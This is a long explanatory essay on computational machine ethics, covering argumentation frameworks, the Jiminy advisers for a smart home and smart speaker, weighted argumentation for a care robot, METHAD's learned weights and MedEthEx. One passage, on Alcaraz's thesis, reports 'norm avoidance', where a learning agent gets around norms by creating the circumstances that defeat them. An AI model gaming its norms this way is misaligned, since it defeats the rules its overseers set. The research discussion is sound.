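In the right-hand column, the doctor gets no advice from the grounded extension and two opposite pieces of advice from the preferred extensions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon write in *Value-based Argumentation* that the grounded test accepts neither side of a dilemma, while the preferred test accepts either side without a reason to choose between them. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever appears in at least one preferred extension, and a sceptical reasoner accepts only what appears in all of them. Credulous and sceptical reasoning closely resemble Horty's permissive and cautious ways of deriving oughts.

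A program can go through the attacks and easily confirm that a proposed set of arguments is conflict-free and defends its members. Deciding whether an argument belongs to any preferred extension is much harder. This problem is NP-complete, so every known general method can take exponential time in the worst case.

### Where an attack can land

Dung's framework takes the attacks as given. Structured argumentation works them out from how the arguments are built. In ASPIC+, a well-known framework of this kind, an argument is a derivation from premises by strict and defeasible rules, and an attack can land in three places:

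- A *rebutting* attack opposes the conclusion, as Refusal and Harm do to each other.
- An *undermining* attack opposes a premise. A new blood test showing that the patient has stopped bleeding would undermine Harm.
- An *undercutting* attack opposes the step from premise to conclusion. Delirium does not deny that the patient refused. It denies that this refusal is a reason to withhold treatment, much as Horty's excluded defaults do.

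ASPIC+ then uses priorities to decide which attacks succeed. A rebutting attack fails if the attacker is weaker than what it attacks, while an undercutting attack succeeds whatever the priorities. (Other systems give each attack a numerical weight.)

Some structured systems do not need ranked rules. In *Defeasible Logic Programming*, García and Simari compare whole arguments, so the programmer need not supply priorities. Their program can return "undecided", as it does on whether Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. In some other systems, indecision on one question spreads to every question that depends on it. García and Simari's program still decides whether Nixon owned a gun, even though one of the rules about guns mentions pacifists. A clinical program needs the same ability, since an open question about a transfusion should not stop it from advising on pain relief.

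### Letting values decide which attacks succeed

Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation gives a reason for choosing between preferred extensions. Each argument promotes a value, and an *audience* is an ordering of the values. He takes the idea of an audience from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument's force depends on whom it addresses. The central definition is:

*A* defeats *B* for an audience if *A* attacks *B* and the audience does not prefer *B*'s value to *A*'s.

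An attack fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacking argument's value. Suppose that the patient was lucid, that Refusal promotes autonomy and that Harm promotes welfare. If the audience prefers autonomy, Harm's attack on Refusal fails and Refusal's attack on Harm succeeds, so the doctor should withhold the transfusion. If the audience prefers welfare, the doctor should give it.

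Arguments about facts need different treatment, because whether a patient is delirious does not depend on how anyone ranks values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe the usual solution, which is to assign factual arguments the value "truth" and have every audience rank it first. With Delirium back in the framework, even the audience that ranks autonomy above welfare accepts the transfusion, because Delirium defeats Refusal and no other argument opposes Harm.

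Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, and *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does. An argument can be objectively acceptable even when it belongs to a cycle of attacks. Suppose X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, and Z attacks X. Under Dung's definitions, only the empty set is admissible, and there is no stable extension. Now suppose X and Y promote welfare and Z promotes autonomy. If an audience prefers autonomy, Y's attack on Z fails, so Z stands. If an audience prefers welfare, Z's attack on X fails, so X defeats Y and Z has no attacker left. Both audiences accept Z, so they can agree on what to do even though they disagree about which value matters more.

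If every circle of attacks includes arguments for at least two values, every audience with a full ranking has exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty. Somewhere in each circle, an argument for a less preferred value attacks an argument for a more preferred one. That attack fails, which breaks the circle. Once all the circles are broken, a program can find the extension by accepting the arguments without attackers, removing whatever they defeat, and repeating until no arguments are left. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

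The condition excludes some real dilemmas, such as the case of the two drowning swimmers. The arguments for saving each swimmer attack each other and promote the same value, so no ranking of values puts one argument above the other.

### A smart home that might call the police

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) applies these ideas to a dispute between several parties. In its example, a house with cameras and air sensors detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, and possession is illegal where the family lives. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. Unlike decision-support software, the house acts by itself, but the reasoning would be the same if it only recommended an action.

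The family, the manufacturer and the legal system each supply their own norms, labelled with the values that the norms serve. Together with an observation, these produce five arguments:

| Argument | Source | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, parents should hear of bad behaviour, and once they have, nobody should alert the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
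| B | Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, and someone should alert the police to illegal behaviour | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | The company should do good to its consumers, so it should not report them to the police unless the law requires it | Good to consumers, privacy |
| D | Child | If the smoking is medical, it does not follow that it is illegal | None |
| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational | None |

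A and B rebut each other, and so do B and C. D undercuts B by attacking its step from smoking to illegality. E undermines D by attacking its assumption that the purpose is medical.

Nothing attacks E, so E is accepted and D is rejected. B still conflicts with A and C, which gives two preferred extensions. In {B, E} the house calls the police, and in {A, C, E} it does not. The grounded extension contains only E, so it establishes that the smoking is recreational but not what the house should do.

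If the smoking had been medical, there would have been no argument E to defeat D. D would have defeated B, leaving {A, C, D} as the only preferred extension. The house would not have called the police, and nobody would have had to rank legality against family autonomy.

The table also contains a small translation error. C attacks B, which asserts that the law requires a report, even though the manufacturer's norm gives way in that case. The error is harmless here because A also attacks B. But if the parents withdrew their argument, the manufacturer's argument would keep not calling the police as an option, contrary to the norm's own wording.

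### Comparing sets of values

To choose between the two extensions, Liao and colleagues rank the six values in this order: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. Bench-Capon's definition doesn't apply directly, since he gives each argument one value and most of these arguments have several. They therefore find the extensions without using the values, then compare all the values each extension promotes. Calling the police promotes legality and health, while not calling them promotes responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health.

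A ranking of single values does not yet say how to rank sets of them. Liao and colleagues give two definitions:

- *Democratic*: V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if, for every value in V₂, V₁ contains a value that ranks at least as high.
- *Elitist*: V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if V₂ contains some value that every value in V₁ equals or outranks.

The names "democratic" and "elitist" are misleading. When all the values can be ranked in a single order, the democratic definition compares the highest value in each set, and the elitist definition compares the lowest.

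Under the democratic definition, calling the police wins, because legality is at the top of the list and only that extension promotes it. Under the elitist definition, the two extensions tie and both are kept, because health is at the bottom of the list and both promote it. The facts, the norms and the ranking are the same in both cases, so whether the house has a reason to report a teenager to the police depends on a definition that the family would probably never see.

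The effect is larger than this one ranking suggests. Six values can be ranked in 720 ways without ties, and the two definitions sort those rankings as follows:

| Definition | Call the police | Do not call | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 120 | 480 | 120 |
| Elitist | 480 | 120 | 120 |

Under the democratic definition, the house calls the police only if legality ranks first. Promoting more values helps an extension under this definition but hurts it under the elitist one, where an extension loses if it alone promotes the lowest-ranked value. This is usually true of an extension that promotes five of the six values.

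Neither definition is easy to defend as ethics. If the parents stopped labelling their norm about marijuana as a matter of health, the lowest value on their side would be "good to consumers", which is above health in the original ranking. Under the elitist definition, the parents would then win, and the house should not call the police, just because the parents had one value fewer on their side. The democratic definition avoids this, but it brings back the problem of accruing reasons. It ignores everything below the top value, so no combination of responsibility, privacy and autonomy could ever outweigh legality.

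Liao and colleagues assume the democratic definition when they work out what explanation the house would generate for its decision, but they do not argue for either definition. A hospital that bought such software would need to ask which definition the software used, as well as the ranking of the values.

### The Jiminy Advisor

The same group's later paper, *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), drops the ranking of values. It sets no fixed order of values or parties, because the parties may not agree on one. The program it describes is named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience, and advises another program on what to do.

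The parties now supply norms of three types. Regulative norms impose obligations, permissive norms make exceptions to them, and constitutive norms classify things, as when a signature counts as a contract. A few priorities follow from these types. Permissions prevail over obligations, and so do facts and classifications, which prevents wishful thinking. All parties share the same observed facts. A dilemma exists when the extensions, taken together, contain conflicting obligations.

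The running example is a smart speaker that overhears signs of a plan endangering many lives. Each party's norms, applied to the facts, yield the following:

- The law requires the speaker to comply with the law. It also requires any company doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.
- The household wants the speaker to protect its users' privacy, and also to report grave dangers to the authorities.
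- The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects such a danger. It also states that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

Jiminy first determines each party's advice separately. The law's advice is to comply with the law, and the manufacturer's is to collect data. For the household, privacy conflicts with reporting and takes priority. Because the three pieces of advice conflict, Jiminy then runs a three-step procedure.

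1. **Combine the arguments.** Jiminy puts every party's arguments into one framework, so that they can attack one another. Two preferred extensions remain. In one, the speaker collects data without permission and reports the threat, and in the other it protects privacy.
2. **Combine the norms.** Jiminy now builds arguments that use norms from several parties. The manufacturer's classification and the law's norm together imply that the speaker must comply with the GDPR. This makes things worse, because there are now three extensions: comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat; collect data and report the threat; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy.
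3. **Choose between the parties.** Jiminy applies its own rules about which party prevails in which circumstances. If a device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. If there is a grave danger, the law outranks the household, and if there is none, the household outranks the law. One extension survives, in which the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat.

Combining norms can also end a dispute. In a variant of the example, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission not to protect users' privacy. The manufacturer's classification triggers the permission, which defeats the arguments for protecting privacy and for collecting data without consent. Only one extension remains, so Jiminy doesn't have to choose between the parties.

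For the choice in step 3, the definitions prevent a party from activating a preference for itself based only on its own opinion. Otherwise, a party could classify the situation in a way that gives it priority, for example by calling an ordinary quarrel a grave danger.

In a short summary also called *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues explain that the parties don't settle these cases before the device is installed because the parties can change during its lifetime. Keeping their norms separate, rather than merging them into one code, lets an engineer add or remove a party and preserves a record of who supported which decision. If Mrs A. moved to another hospital, the new hospital's norms could replace the old ones without changing hers.

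The separate norms can still interact in ways that nobody intended. After step 1 of the speaker example, the duty to comply with the law appears in neither extension. The manufacturer's argument for collecting data without permission attacks compliance, but the example doesn't include an attack in the other direction. Only the privacy argument could counter the manufacturer's, and it also conflicts with compliance. The duty returns in step 2, when the argument about the GDPR attacks the manufacturer's. If the procedure had stopped before then, as Liao and colleagues suggest it might when time is short, the duty to comply with the law would have been left out because one conflict was entered in only one direction.

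### When the arguments do not decide

Choosing between parties may still leave several extensions, or none. Liao and colleagues offer two options for these cases. Jiminy can leave the available actions unrestricted and let the program it advises choose, or it can pass on the obligations from a largest possible group of extensions that do not conflict. They call the second option more biased but constructive, and they leave open how to pick the group. Their summary adds that engineers can specify a final default for each kind of situation in advance.

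Critics can fairly object that a method for resolving conflicts between duties should not leave them unresolved. The objection is stronger when the software drives a car, which has to act, than when it advises a doctor. It can tell the doctor that autonomy and welfare each support a defensible course and that no further argument favors either one. On Ross's view, this report may be accurate, but it would still disappoint a doctor who already knew the duties conflicted and consulted the program for that reason.

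The advice depends on which kind of extension the program computes, a more technical difficulty that Liao and colleagues acknowledge. They use preferred extensions in their example because these accept as many arguments as possible. They warn that grounded extensions easily lead to empty recommendations and that stable extensions may not exist.

In the speaker example, if Jiminy used the grounded extension in step 1, it would accept the facts and the manufacturer's classification but none of the obligations. Under the paper's definitions, the dilemma would then count as resolved, because no accepted obligations would conflict. Jiminy would stop and send an empty recommendation, even though the parties still disagreed.

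Atkinson and Bench-Capon's results are a partial reply. Once an audience's ranking breaks every circle of attacks, the grounded and preferred extensions coincide, so the choice between them matters only for conflicts the ranking leaves unresolved. But this applies only when there is a ranking, and it doesn't help with the choice between the democratic and elitist definitions, which arises after the extensions are known.

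### Where the ranking comes from

Dung's definitions give no reason to prefer one value or party to another, so someone has to supply one. In 2019, Liao and colleagues expected certification authorities to set the order of values when approving a system for sale, and thought users could set it themselves in systems that cannot do great harm. They also suggested adding a layer in which the parties argue about the order. Arguments in that layer would also attack one another in circles, and the system would need a way to break them, just as Horty's reasoning about priorities ended in a default that someone had written in.

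By 2023 the order of values was gone, but the rules for choosing between the parties serve the same purpose. The speaker reports the threat and overrides its users' privacy because a rule puts the law above the household when there is grave danger. Liao and colleagues take these rules as given and say that where they come from depends on the field of use. Checking that the program applies such a rule correctly does not show whether agreement among the parties would justify it.

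Defenders of the method can answer that the arguments reduce how much anyone has to rank. In the smart home case, medical use would have settled the matter under every ranking. Where the ranking does matter, a program can look for the critical comparisons, those whose reversal would make an argument unacceptable. An ethics committee could then debate only autonomy against welfare in this case. Deciding whether an argument is acceptable to some audience, or to all, is in general as hard as the corresponding questions about preferred extensions, but with six values and five arguments a program can try all 720 rankings.

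Fairness between the parties is another problem, which Liao and colleagues raised in 2019. If the manufacturer and the legal system submit their norms first, a user who has read them can write norms to defeat them. In practice, the manufacturer may well have the advantage, since companies have lawyers to draft their norms and most patients do not.

### Writing the arguments

These methods all depend on someone having thought of the relevant arguments, because an argument that nobody attacks wins, however weak it is. In the smart home, the child's argument rests on an assumption about medical use, and it fails only because the house detected that the smoking was recreational. Without that observation, the unsupported assumption would have kept the police away. The Jiminy Advisor is stricter and requires each argument to start from the shared facts, which moves the dispute to those facts. In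 its example, the speaker detects a danger, which Liao and colleagues enter as a fact to keep the example short, though they note that the parties could debate it.

In his doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), supervised by van der Torre, Alcaraz finds that the Jiminy approach often struggles in large and uncertain environments, where the consequences of an action are unclear and some rule will be broken whatever happens. People also have to write the norms by hand, and he considers it even harder to list the reasons that suspend a norm and the further reasons that restore it. He proposes an algorithm that extracts these reasons from data.

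He also uses Jiminy-style advisers to supervise programs that learn by trial and error, and tests them in simulated taxi driving. This exposed a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which the program gets around the norms, for instance by creating the circumstances that defeat one. People do the same when they look for an exemption, and a framework that accepts any exception that no one has argued against makes this easy. The parties would also need to supply an argument against manufactured exceptions.

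The evidence for these systems is mostly proofs and worked examples. The proofs establish, for instance, that Jiminy never accepts two directly conflicting obligations within one extension. The smart home and speaker examples show that the procedures run as defined, but the researchers wrote every party's norms. Neither example tests whether real families, manufacturers and regulators would recognise their own views in the arguments.

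## Giving duties and circumstances numerical weights

A ranking shows which duty prevails but not by how much. A program that ranks autonomy above beneficence respects every refusal, even when the patient could die, while one that ranks beneficence higher overrides every refusal, even to prevent a headache. Most people would want preventing a grave harm to outweigh a slight intrusion on autonomy, but perhaps not a serious one, and an unlikely harm to count for less than a likely one.

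A programmer could divide each duty into grades and rank the combinations of grades. Ten grades of harm and ten of intrusion give 100 combinations to rank, and adding ten grades of likelihood brings the number to 1,000. A formula with two weights covers all of them.

### A weighted sum of duties

Suppose a program advises a nurse whether to put pressure on a resident who refuses a medicine. The nurse rates the harm that the medicine would prevent from 0 to 10, estimates how likely that harm is, and rates the intrusion from 0 to 10. The care home has given beneficence a weight of 1 and autonomy a weight of 2. The score for intervening is then:

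score = 1 × harm × likelihood − 2 × intrusion

The program recommends intervening if the score is above zero.

| Situation | Harm × likelihood | Intrusion | Score | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave, certain harm; repeated reminders | 8 × 1 = 8 | 2 | 4 | Intervene |
| Grave, certain harm; physical force | 8 × 1 = 8 | 6 | −4 | Do not intervene |
| Grave, unlikely harm; repeated reminders | 8 × 0.25 = 2 | 2 | −2 | Do not intervene |

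A bare ranking of the two duties would give the same advice in every row.

Adding weights also lets several weaker reasons together outweigh a stronger one, which ranked rules could do only with an extra rule for each combination. Suppose a patient's refusal has a weight of 10, the expected harm 8, and the needs of the patient's young children 5. Neither the harm nor the children's needs outweigh the refusal alone, but together they total 13 and do.

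The method can accommodate Ross's objection to Moore. If keeping a promise has a weight of 200 units of good in its own right, on top of the 1,000 units it produces, then producing 1,001 units for somebody else does not justify breaking it, but producing 1,300 does. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes MedEthEx, an early adviser on medical dilemmas, as computing such a weighted sum for each possible action.

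The weights in the example make one step of intrusion as bad as two steps of harm. Only this ratio matters, since multiplying both weights by ten doesn't change the recommendation. If the ratio is raised to four to one, the score in the first row falls to zero and the program no longer recommends reminding the resident. A sum can also count the same harm twice, for instance if the nurse enters "risk of death" and "shorter life expectancy" as separate items.

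### Weights on facts instead of principles

Baldi and colleagues give weights only to the facts of the case, such as how great the risk is, and leave the principles unweighted. They do this so that they can use numbers without deciding in advance how much autonomy counts relative to beneficence.

Their method extends assumption-based argumentation, in which an argument is a derivation from assumptions by rules. The rules have no exceptions, so only the assumptions are open to attack. Each assumption has a *contrary*, a statement that counts against it, and one argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of one of the other's assumptions. The ethical principles are the assumptions, the facts are further premises, and the recommended actions are the conclusions. This fits prima facie duties well, because the program relies on a principle until an argument against it succeeds.

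The weights enter in two places:

- **Attacks.** The weight of an attack is the smallest weight among the facts used in the attacking derivation. A principle has infinite weight, so it is never the smallest.
- **Budget.** The program may discard attacks in order to accept arguments that conflict. The cost is the largest weight among the discarded attacks, and it may not exceed a budget that the user sets.

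Baldi and colleagues chose the min-max rule partly because their inputs are imprecise and partly because the solver they use, clingo, handles whole numbers but not decimals. Their general definition allows other ways of combining weights.

A budget is useful when the arguments would otherwise yield no answer. In one of their examples, X attacks Y with weight 2, Y attacks Z with weight 1, and Z attacks X with weight 4. Without a budget, this circle has no stable extension. With a budget of 3, the program can discard X's attack on Y and accept X and Y, or it can discard less weight by dropping Y's attack on Z and accept Y and Z.

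Taking the minimum makes a derivation as strong as its weakest fact, which is sensible when the weights express doubt about the facts but less so when they express moral importance. Taking the maximum is stranger, since discarding ten attacks of weight 7 counts no more than discarding one. The min-max rule therefore lacks one of the main attractions of a weighted sum, that many smaller considerations can add up.

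### The patient who refuses medication

Baldi and colleagues apply the method to a care robot that brings medicine to a patient. The medicine would very probably help, but the patient refuses to take it.

The program calculates the risk of harm using fuzzy risk assessment, a technique that two of the group, Dyoub and Lisi, had developed earlier. Staff rate factors such as the severity of the patient's condition and the patient's mental state, usually from 0 to 10. The program converts each rating into labels from "very low" to "very high". The labels overlap, so a rating of 7 might count as partly "medium" and partly "high". The program then applies rules written in terms of these labels to get a level of risk, which it can convert back into a number.

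In the example, the risk is 0.7. The patient is very reluctant, and this refusal has a weight of 0.9. On the program's whole-number scale, the two facts weigh 7 and 9. Four rules connect them with the principles:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| the patient is at risk, and the program assumes beneficence | give the medicine |
| the patient refuses, and the program assumes autonomy | do not give the medicine |
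| the robot gives the medicine, and the patient refuses | the contrary of autonomy holds |
| the robot does not give the medicine, and the patient is at risk | the contrary of beneficence holds |

The weights follow step by step:

1. "Give the medicine" rests on the risk (7) and beneficence (infinite), so it weighs 7.
2. "Do not give the medicine" rests on the refusal (9) and autonomy (infinite), so it weighs 9.
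3. The attack on autonomy rests on "give the medicine" (7) and the refusal (9), so it weighs 7.
4. The attack on beneficence rests on "do not give the medicine" (9) and the risk (7), so it weighs 7.

In this encoding, the two attacks always have the same weight because each depends on both facts. If the risk weighs *r* and the refusal weighs *f*, both attacks weigh min(*r*, *f*). Adding the weights (16 for each attack) or multiplying them (63 for each) would also make the attacks equal.

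Removing the facts from the last two rules would separate the attacks but make the rules false. Giving medicine to a willing patient does not violate autonomy. When the patient does not refuse, the program correctly accepts both principles and recommends giving the medicine.

Raising the budget can only add extensions, so it cannot break the tie. Below 7, there are two stable extensions, one with autonomy and one with beneficence. At 7 or above, the program can discard both attacks and accept both principles, which adds a third extension containing both "give the medicine" and "do not give the medicine". The first two remain at any budget because the program never has to discard an attack.

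Baldi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the program "slightly" recommends not giving the medicine, because when they compare the weights of the actions after the argumentation has finished, 9 is more than 7. But those are the weights of the refusal and the risk, so anyone could have compared them before writing any rules. The argumentation doesn't supply the recommendation, though it is still of some use to a nurse because it shows which principle each option violates.

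### How easily the advice changes

The program's advice reverses if the risk rises above the weight of the refusal, which is 90. The worked example assumes a risk of 0.7 for a patient with a severity of 90 per cent and a reduction in mental capacity of 80 per cent. However, the paper's description of the risk assessment gives a risk of 95 per cent for the same severity and reduction in capacity. With that figure, entered as 95, the program would favour giving the medicine.

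Baldi and colleagues report no sensitivity analysis, which would test how far the inputs can move before the advice changes. The example is small enough to do one by hand:

| Possible error in each rating | Combinations | Do not give | Tie | Give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one step | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Up to two steps (with a maximum of 10) | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 |

The advice is reasonably robust to small errors. But the two figures for the risk to the same patient differ by two and a half steps, and nothing in the output would show a nurse that the advice depended on which one was used.

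### A clinical adviser with learned weights

Weights can also be chosen to reproduce ethicists' decisions in cases they have already judged. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) did this in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* for METHAD, a program that advises whether to carry out a medical intervention. It covers autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence. The researchers left out justice because health systems differ too much over what counts as a fair distribution of resources.

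A user describes the case through 20 inputs, which include:

- the patient's present health and likely future without the intervention;
- the possible gains and losses in life expectancy and quality of life, with the likelihood of each;
- whether the patient cares more about a longer life or a better one, and how much risk the patient will accept;
- whether the patient is of age and can make the decision, on a scale with four levels;
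- if the patient cannot decide, how well a living will fits the situation and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

METHAD processes these inputs with a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network of named nodes joined by weighted connections. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes stand for facts, others for principles, and one gives the recommendation. At each step, every node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, multiplied by the connection weights, and an S-shaped curve converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values settle. An output near 0 means strong opposition to the intervention, an output near 1 means strong support, and the researchers count 0.5 or more as approval.

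Suppose only two nodes influence the recommendation in a simplified network: a medical benefit of 0.9 and a competent patient's refusal of 1, with connection weights of 0.8 and −1. The sum is 0.72 − 1 = −0.28. The curve 1/(1 + e⁻⁵ˣ) turns this into about 0.20, so the program recommends against treatment. If the weight of the refusal were −0.6, the sum would be 0.12 and the output about 0.65, so the program would recommend treating the patient despite the refusal.

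METHAD finds its weights with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of weights. In each round, it keeps the sets whose outputs come closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them, and makes occasional random changes. The rounds continue until the results stop improving or reach a preset standard.

The 69 cases came from published collections. Many included a suggested solution, and for the rest, the team's ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would most probably decide. Meier and colleagues considered court judgments but rejected them because what is legal is not always ethical. They also rejected public surveys, which cannot capture the detail of a clinical case. They added variations of the cases with a single input changed to help the program identify which facts matter.

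The researchers trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits and training ten networks for each. METHAD agreed with the ethicists on 92 per cent of the training cases and 75 per cent of the unseen ones, or about 17 of the 23 unseen cases in each split.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
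| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

The figures for the smaller groups mean little on their own, and agreement is a rough measure. An output of 0.55 counts as correct when the ethicists' answer is 1, but an output of 0.45 counts as wrong when their answer is 0.6, even though it is closer. Meier and colleagues therefore also report the average distance from the ethicists' answers, which was 0.11 on the training cases and 0.23 on the unseen ones.

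### Why competent refusals went wrong

Refusal of treatment has the best result in the table, but it was the category that caused trouble during development. When a fully competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, such as a Jehovah's Witness declining a blood transfusion, METHAD's score for treating the patient anyway was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high.

Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, attributes this to the training cases. In most of them, patients wanted treatments that brought great benefits at little risk, so autonomy and beneficence supported the same decision. The cases included too few refusals for METHAD to learn that autonomy can override even an enormous benefit. After the team added variations in which autonomy was the deciding factor, METHAD recommended respecting such a refusal.

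The correction worked, but it also shows a weakness in the case for weights. According to Meier and colleagues, most ethicists agree that doctors must not override a competent patient's decision to refuse a transfusion, even if the patient will certainly die. A priority-based program can express this in one line that a reviewer can find. METHAD needed extra cases, chosen by people who already knew the answer they wanted, and the result is spread over the weights of many connections. Weights are most useful for duties that yield gradually to competing considerations.

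Chatbots have had trouble with the same kind of case. In a test published in 2023, ChatGPT advised on a woman in labour who refused a caesarean section. Meier criticises it for treating an intervention against her wishes as ethically equivalent whether it protected only her or the baby as well. He cautions that a system's successors may not have the same faults.

### Objections and replies

METHAD attracted a good deal of criticism, and Meier, Hein and colleagues list 26 commentaries on their project page, *METHAD*. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of the inputs are subjective, so two users could enter different numbers for the same patient and get different advice. The original article supports this objection, noting that people who have never had a particular disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have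 it. A doctor filling in the form alone might therefore enter a lower figure than the patient would. Meier and colleagues encourage patients to take part for this reason, though unconscious patients cannot.

Coin and Dubljević also see a bias towards intervention. They point out that METHAD has no neutral midpoint, since 0.5 already counts as approval. An output of exactly 0.5 must be rare, so the rule for ties can have little effect by itself. The lack of an undecided range is more serious, because almost identical cases scoring 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite advice. Meier and colleagues partly address this by showing the user the number, so that a doctor can recognise a borderline case and examine it more carefully.

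Coin and Dubljević also argue that METHAD is biased because it evaluates outcomes twice, as benefits and as harms, while leaving out fairness. This argument is less convincing as it stands, because a longer life and a painful side effect are different outcomes, and training can reduce the weight of items that overlap. Still, the early errors with competent refusals were in the direction they would predict. Their own model scores the person acting, the act and its consequences separately, with zero for missing information. They would first use it only where all three scores point the same way, which avoids bias in hard cases by leaving them undecided.

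Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, are more positive about the weights. People often don't know how much each consideration influenced their own judgement, but a committee that rejects the program's advice can identify the weight it disagrees with. It then has to explain why beneficence, for example, should count for more in this case.

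They doubt that METHAD can be more accurate than the committees whose decisions it learns from. A program that detects lung cancer can outperform radiologists because later tests reveal which early scans they misread, but no later test reveals which ethical decisions were wrong. Weights that fit easy cases also may not fit hard ones. Most people accept short-term pain for an adult whose life an operation would probably save, but that doesn't mean the same trade-off justifies three months of painful intensive care for a child with a tiny chance of an acceptable life.

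Meier and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They do not regard committee decisions as morally objective, and they aimed to reproduce the advice that committees typically give. *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist* (2022), another of the commentaries, raises doubts about whether the training data are representative and whether the ethical framework can be programmed at all. The abstract of the team's published reply to the commentaries, available on PhilArchive, separates criticism of how they built METHAD from the question of whether anyone should use such a system. By 2026, Meier considered 75 per cent agreement good for a pilot but much too low for clinical use. He recommends such programs for teaching and would leave real decisions to people for now.

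### Whether harm and refusal share a scale

Comparing a risk of 7 with a refusal of 9 assumes that a step on one scale matters as much as a step on the other. Baldi and colleagues set out to avoid weighting the principles, but their comparison of the two actions in effect gives autonomy and beneficence equal weight. The user never sees this weighting because it is one to one.

The numbers cannot justify the robot's advice, because the advice can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose staff record a patient's reluctance as "slight", "moderate", "very" or "absolute". They could convert these labels into 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, or into 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. Both scales keep the labels in order, and nothing about the patient favours either one. But a very reluctant patient's refusal is 0.9 on the first scale, above the risk of 0.7, and 0.6 on the second, below it, so changing the scale reverses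 the advice. The min-max rule requires less of the numbers than a weighted sum does, because it uses only which number is larger, not by how much. But it still requires refusal and risk, which are different kinds of fact, to be meaningfully comparable.

It is also unclear what the second number measures. A competent patient who calmly says no has the same right to refuse as one who shouts, and a delirious patient's firm refusal may carry little authority. In the medication example, reduced mental capacity raises the risk but does not lower the weight of the refusal. Under Dennis and Perea del Olmo's rules for Mrs A., doubts about her capacity were at least a reason to question her refusal. METHAD does better because its questions cover capacity, living wills and surrogates instead of how strongly the patient objects.

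METHAD also avoids assuming an exchange rate by inferring one from the ethicists' decisions. If they consistently accept a certain intrusion to prevent a certain harm, the weights will come to reflect that. But with 54 connections and only 69 original cases, networks with quite different weights may give the same answers on nearly all of those cases and different answers for the next patient. This would explain the fall from 92 to 75 per cent on unseen cases, though Meier and colleagues note that some fall is normal with small datasets.

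Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest a more modest use for such programs: showing which weights lead to which decision and letting people disagree about the weights. In the medication example, with a risk of 7 and a refusal of 9, withholding the medicine is right if one step of refusal counts for more than 7/9, or about 0.78, of a step of risk. If the risk is 9.5, one step of refusal must count for more than about 1.06 steps of risk. A nurse who thinks each step of a competent refusal should count for at least twice as much as a step of risk can therefore withhold the medicine without settling which risk estimate is correct. Someone who denies that refusal and risk have any exchange rate will reject both thresholds.

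## Learning how duties rank from judged cases

People who can't agree on how to weigh risk against refusal in general may still agree about a particular patient. If someone refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of an irrational fear, most ethicists would want the doctor to talk to the patient again, though few could put a number on how much the fear weakens the refusal. Methods that learn from cases rely on such agreement. People decide a number of cases, and a program infers a principle that fits all the decisions and can be applied to new cases. METHAD also learned from cases, but it stores the result in 54 connection weights, whereas the methods below produce rules that a doctor can read.

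The best-known version comes from Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) argue that in many particular dilemmas ethicists agree on which features matter and what to do, and that a program can find the principle by generalising from those cases. They add that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. The cases also serve as evidence for the learned principle. Each clause can be traced to the cases that produced it, so a doctor who doubts the advice can look up those cases and consider whether the present patient is similar.

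Learning how duties rank from judged cases fits Ross's view of moral verdicts as considered opinions better than fixing the ranking in advance does. A new case can change a principle drawn from such opinions.

### MedEthEx and EthEl

The Andersons and Chris Armen built MedEthEx, described in 2006, for a single dilemma. A patient has refused treatment, and a health care worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program uses three duties: respect for autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence. Each action gets a number for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. The program then subtracts one action's numbers from the other's and works only with the differences.

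For the patient with the irrational fear, one might enter:

| Duty | Try again | Accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Beneficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Respect for autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

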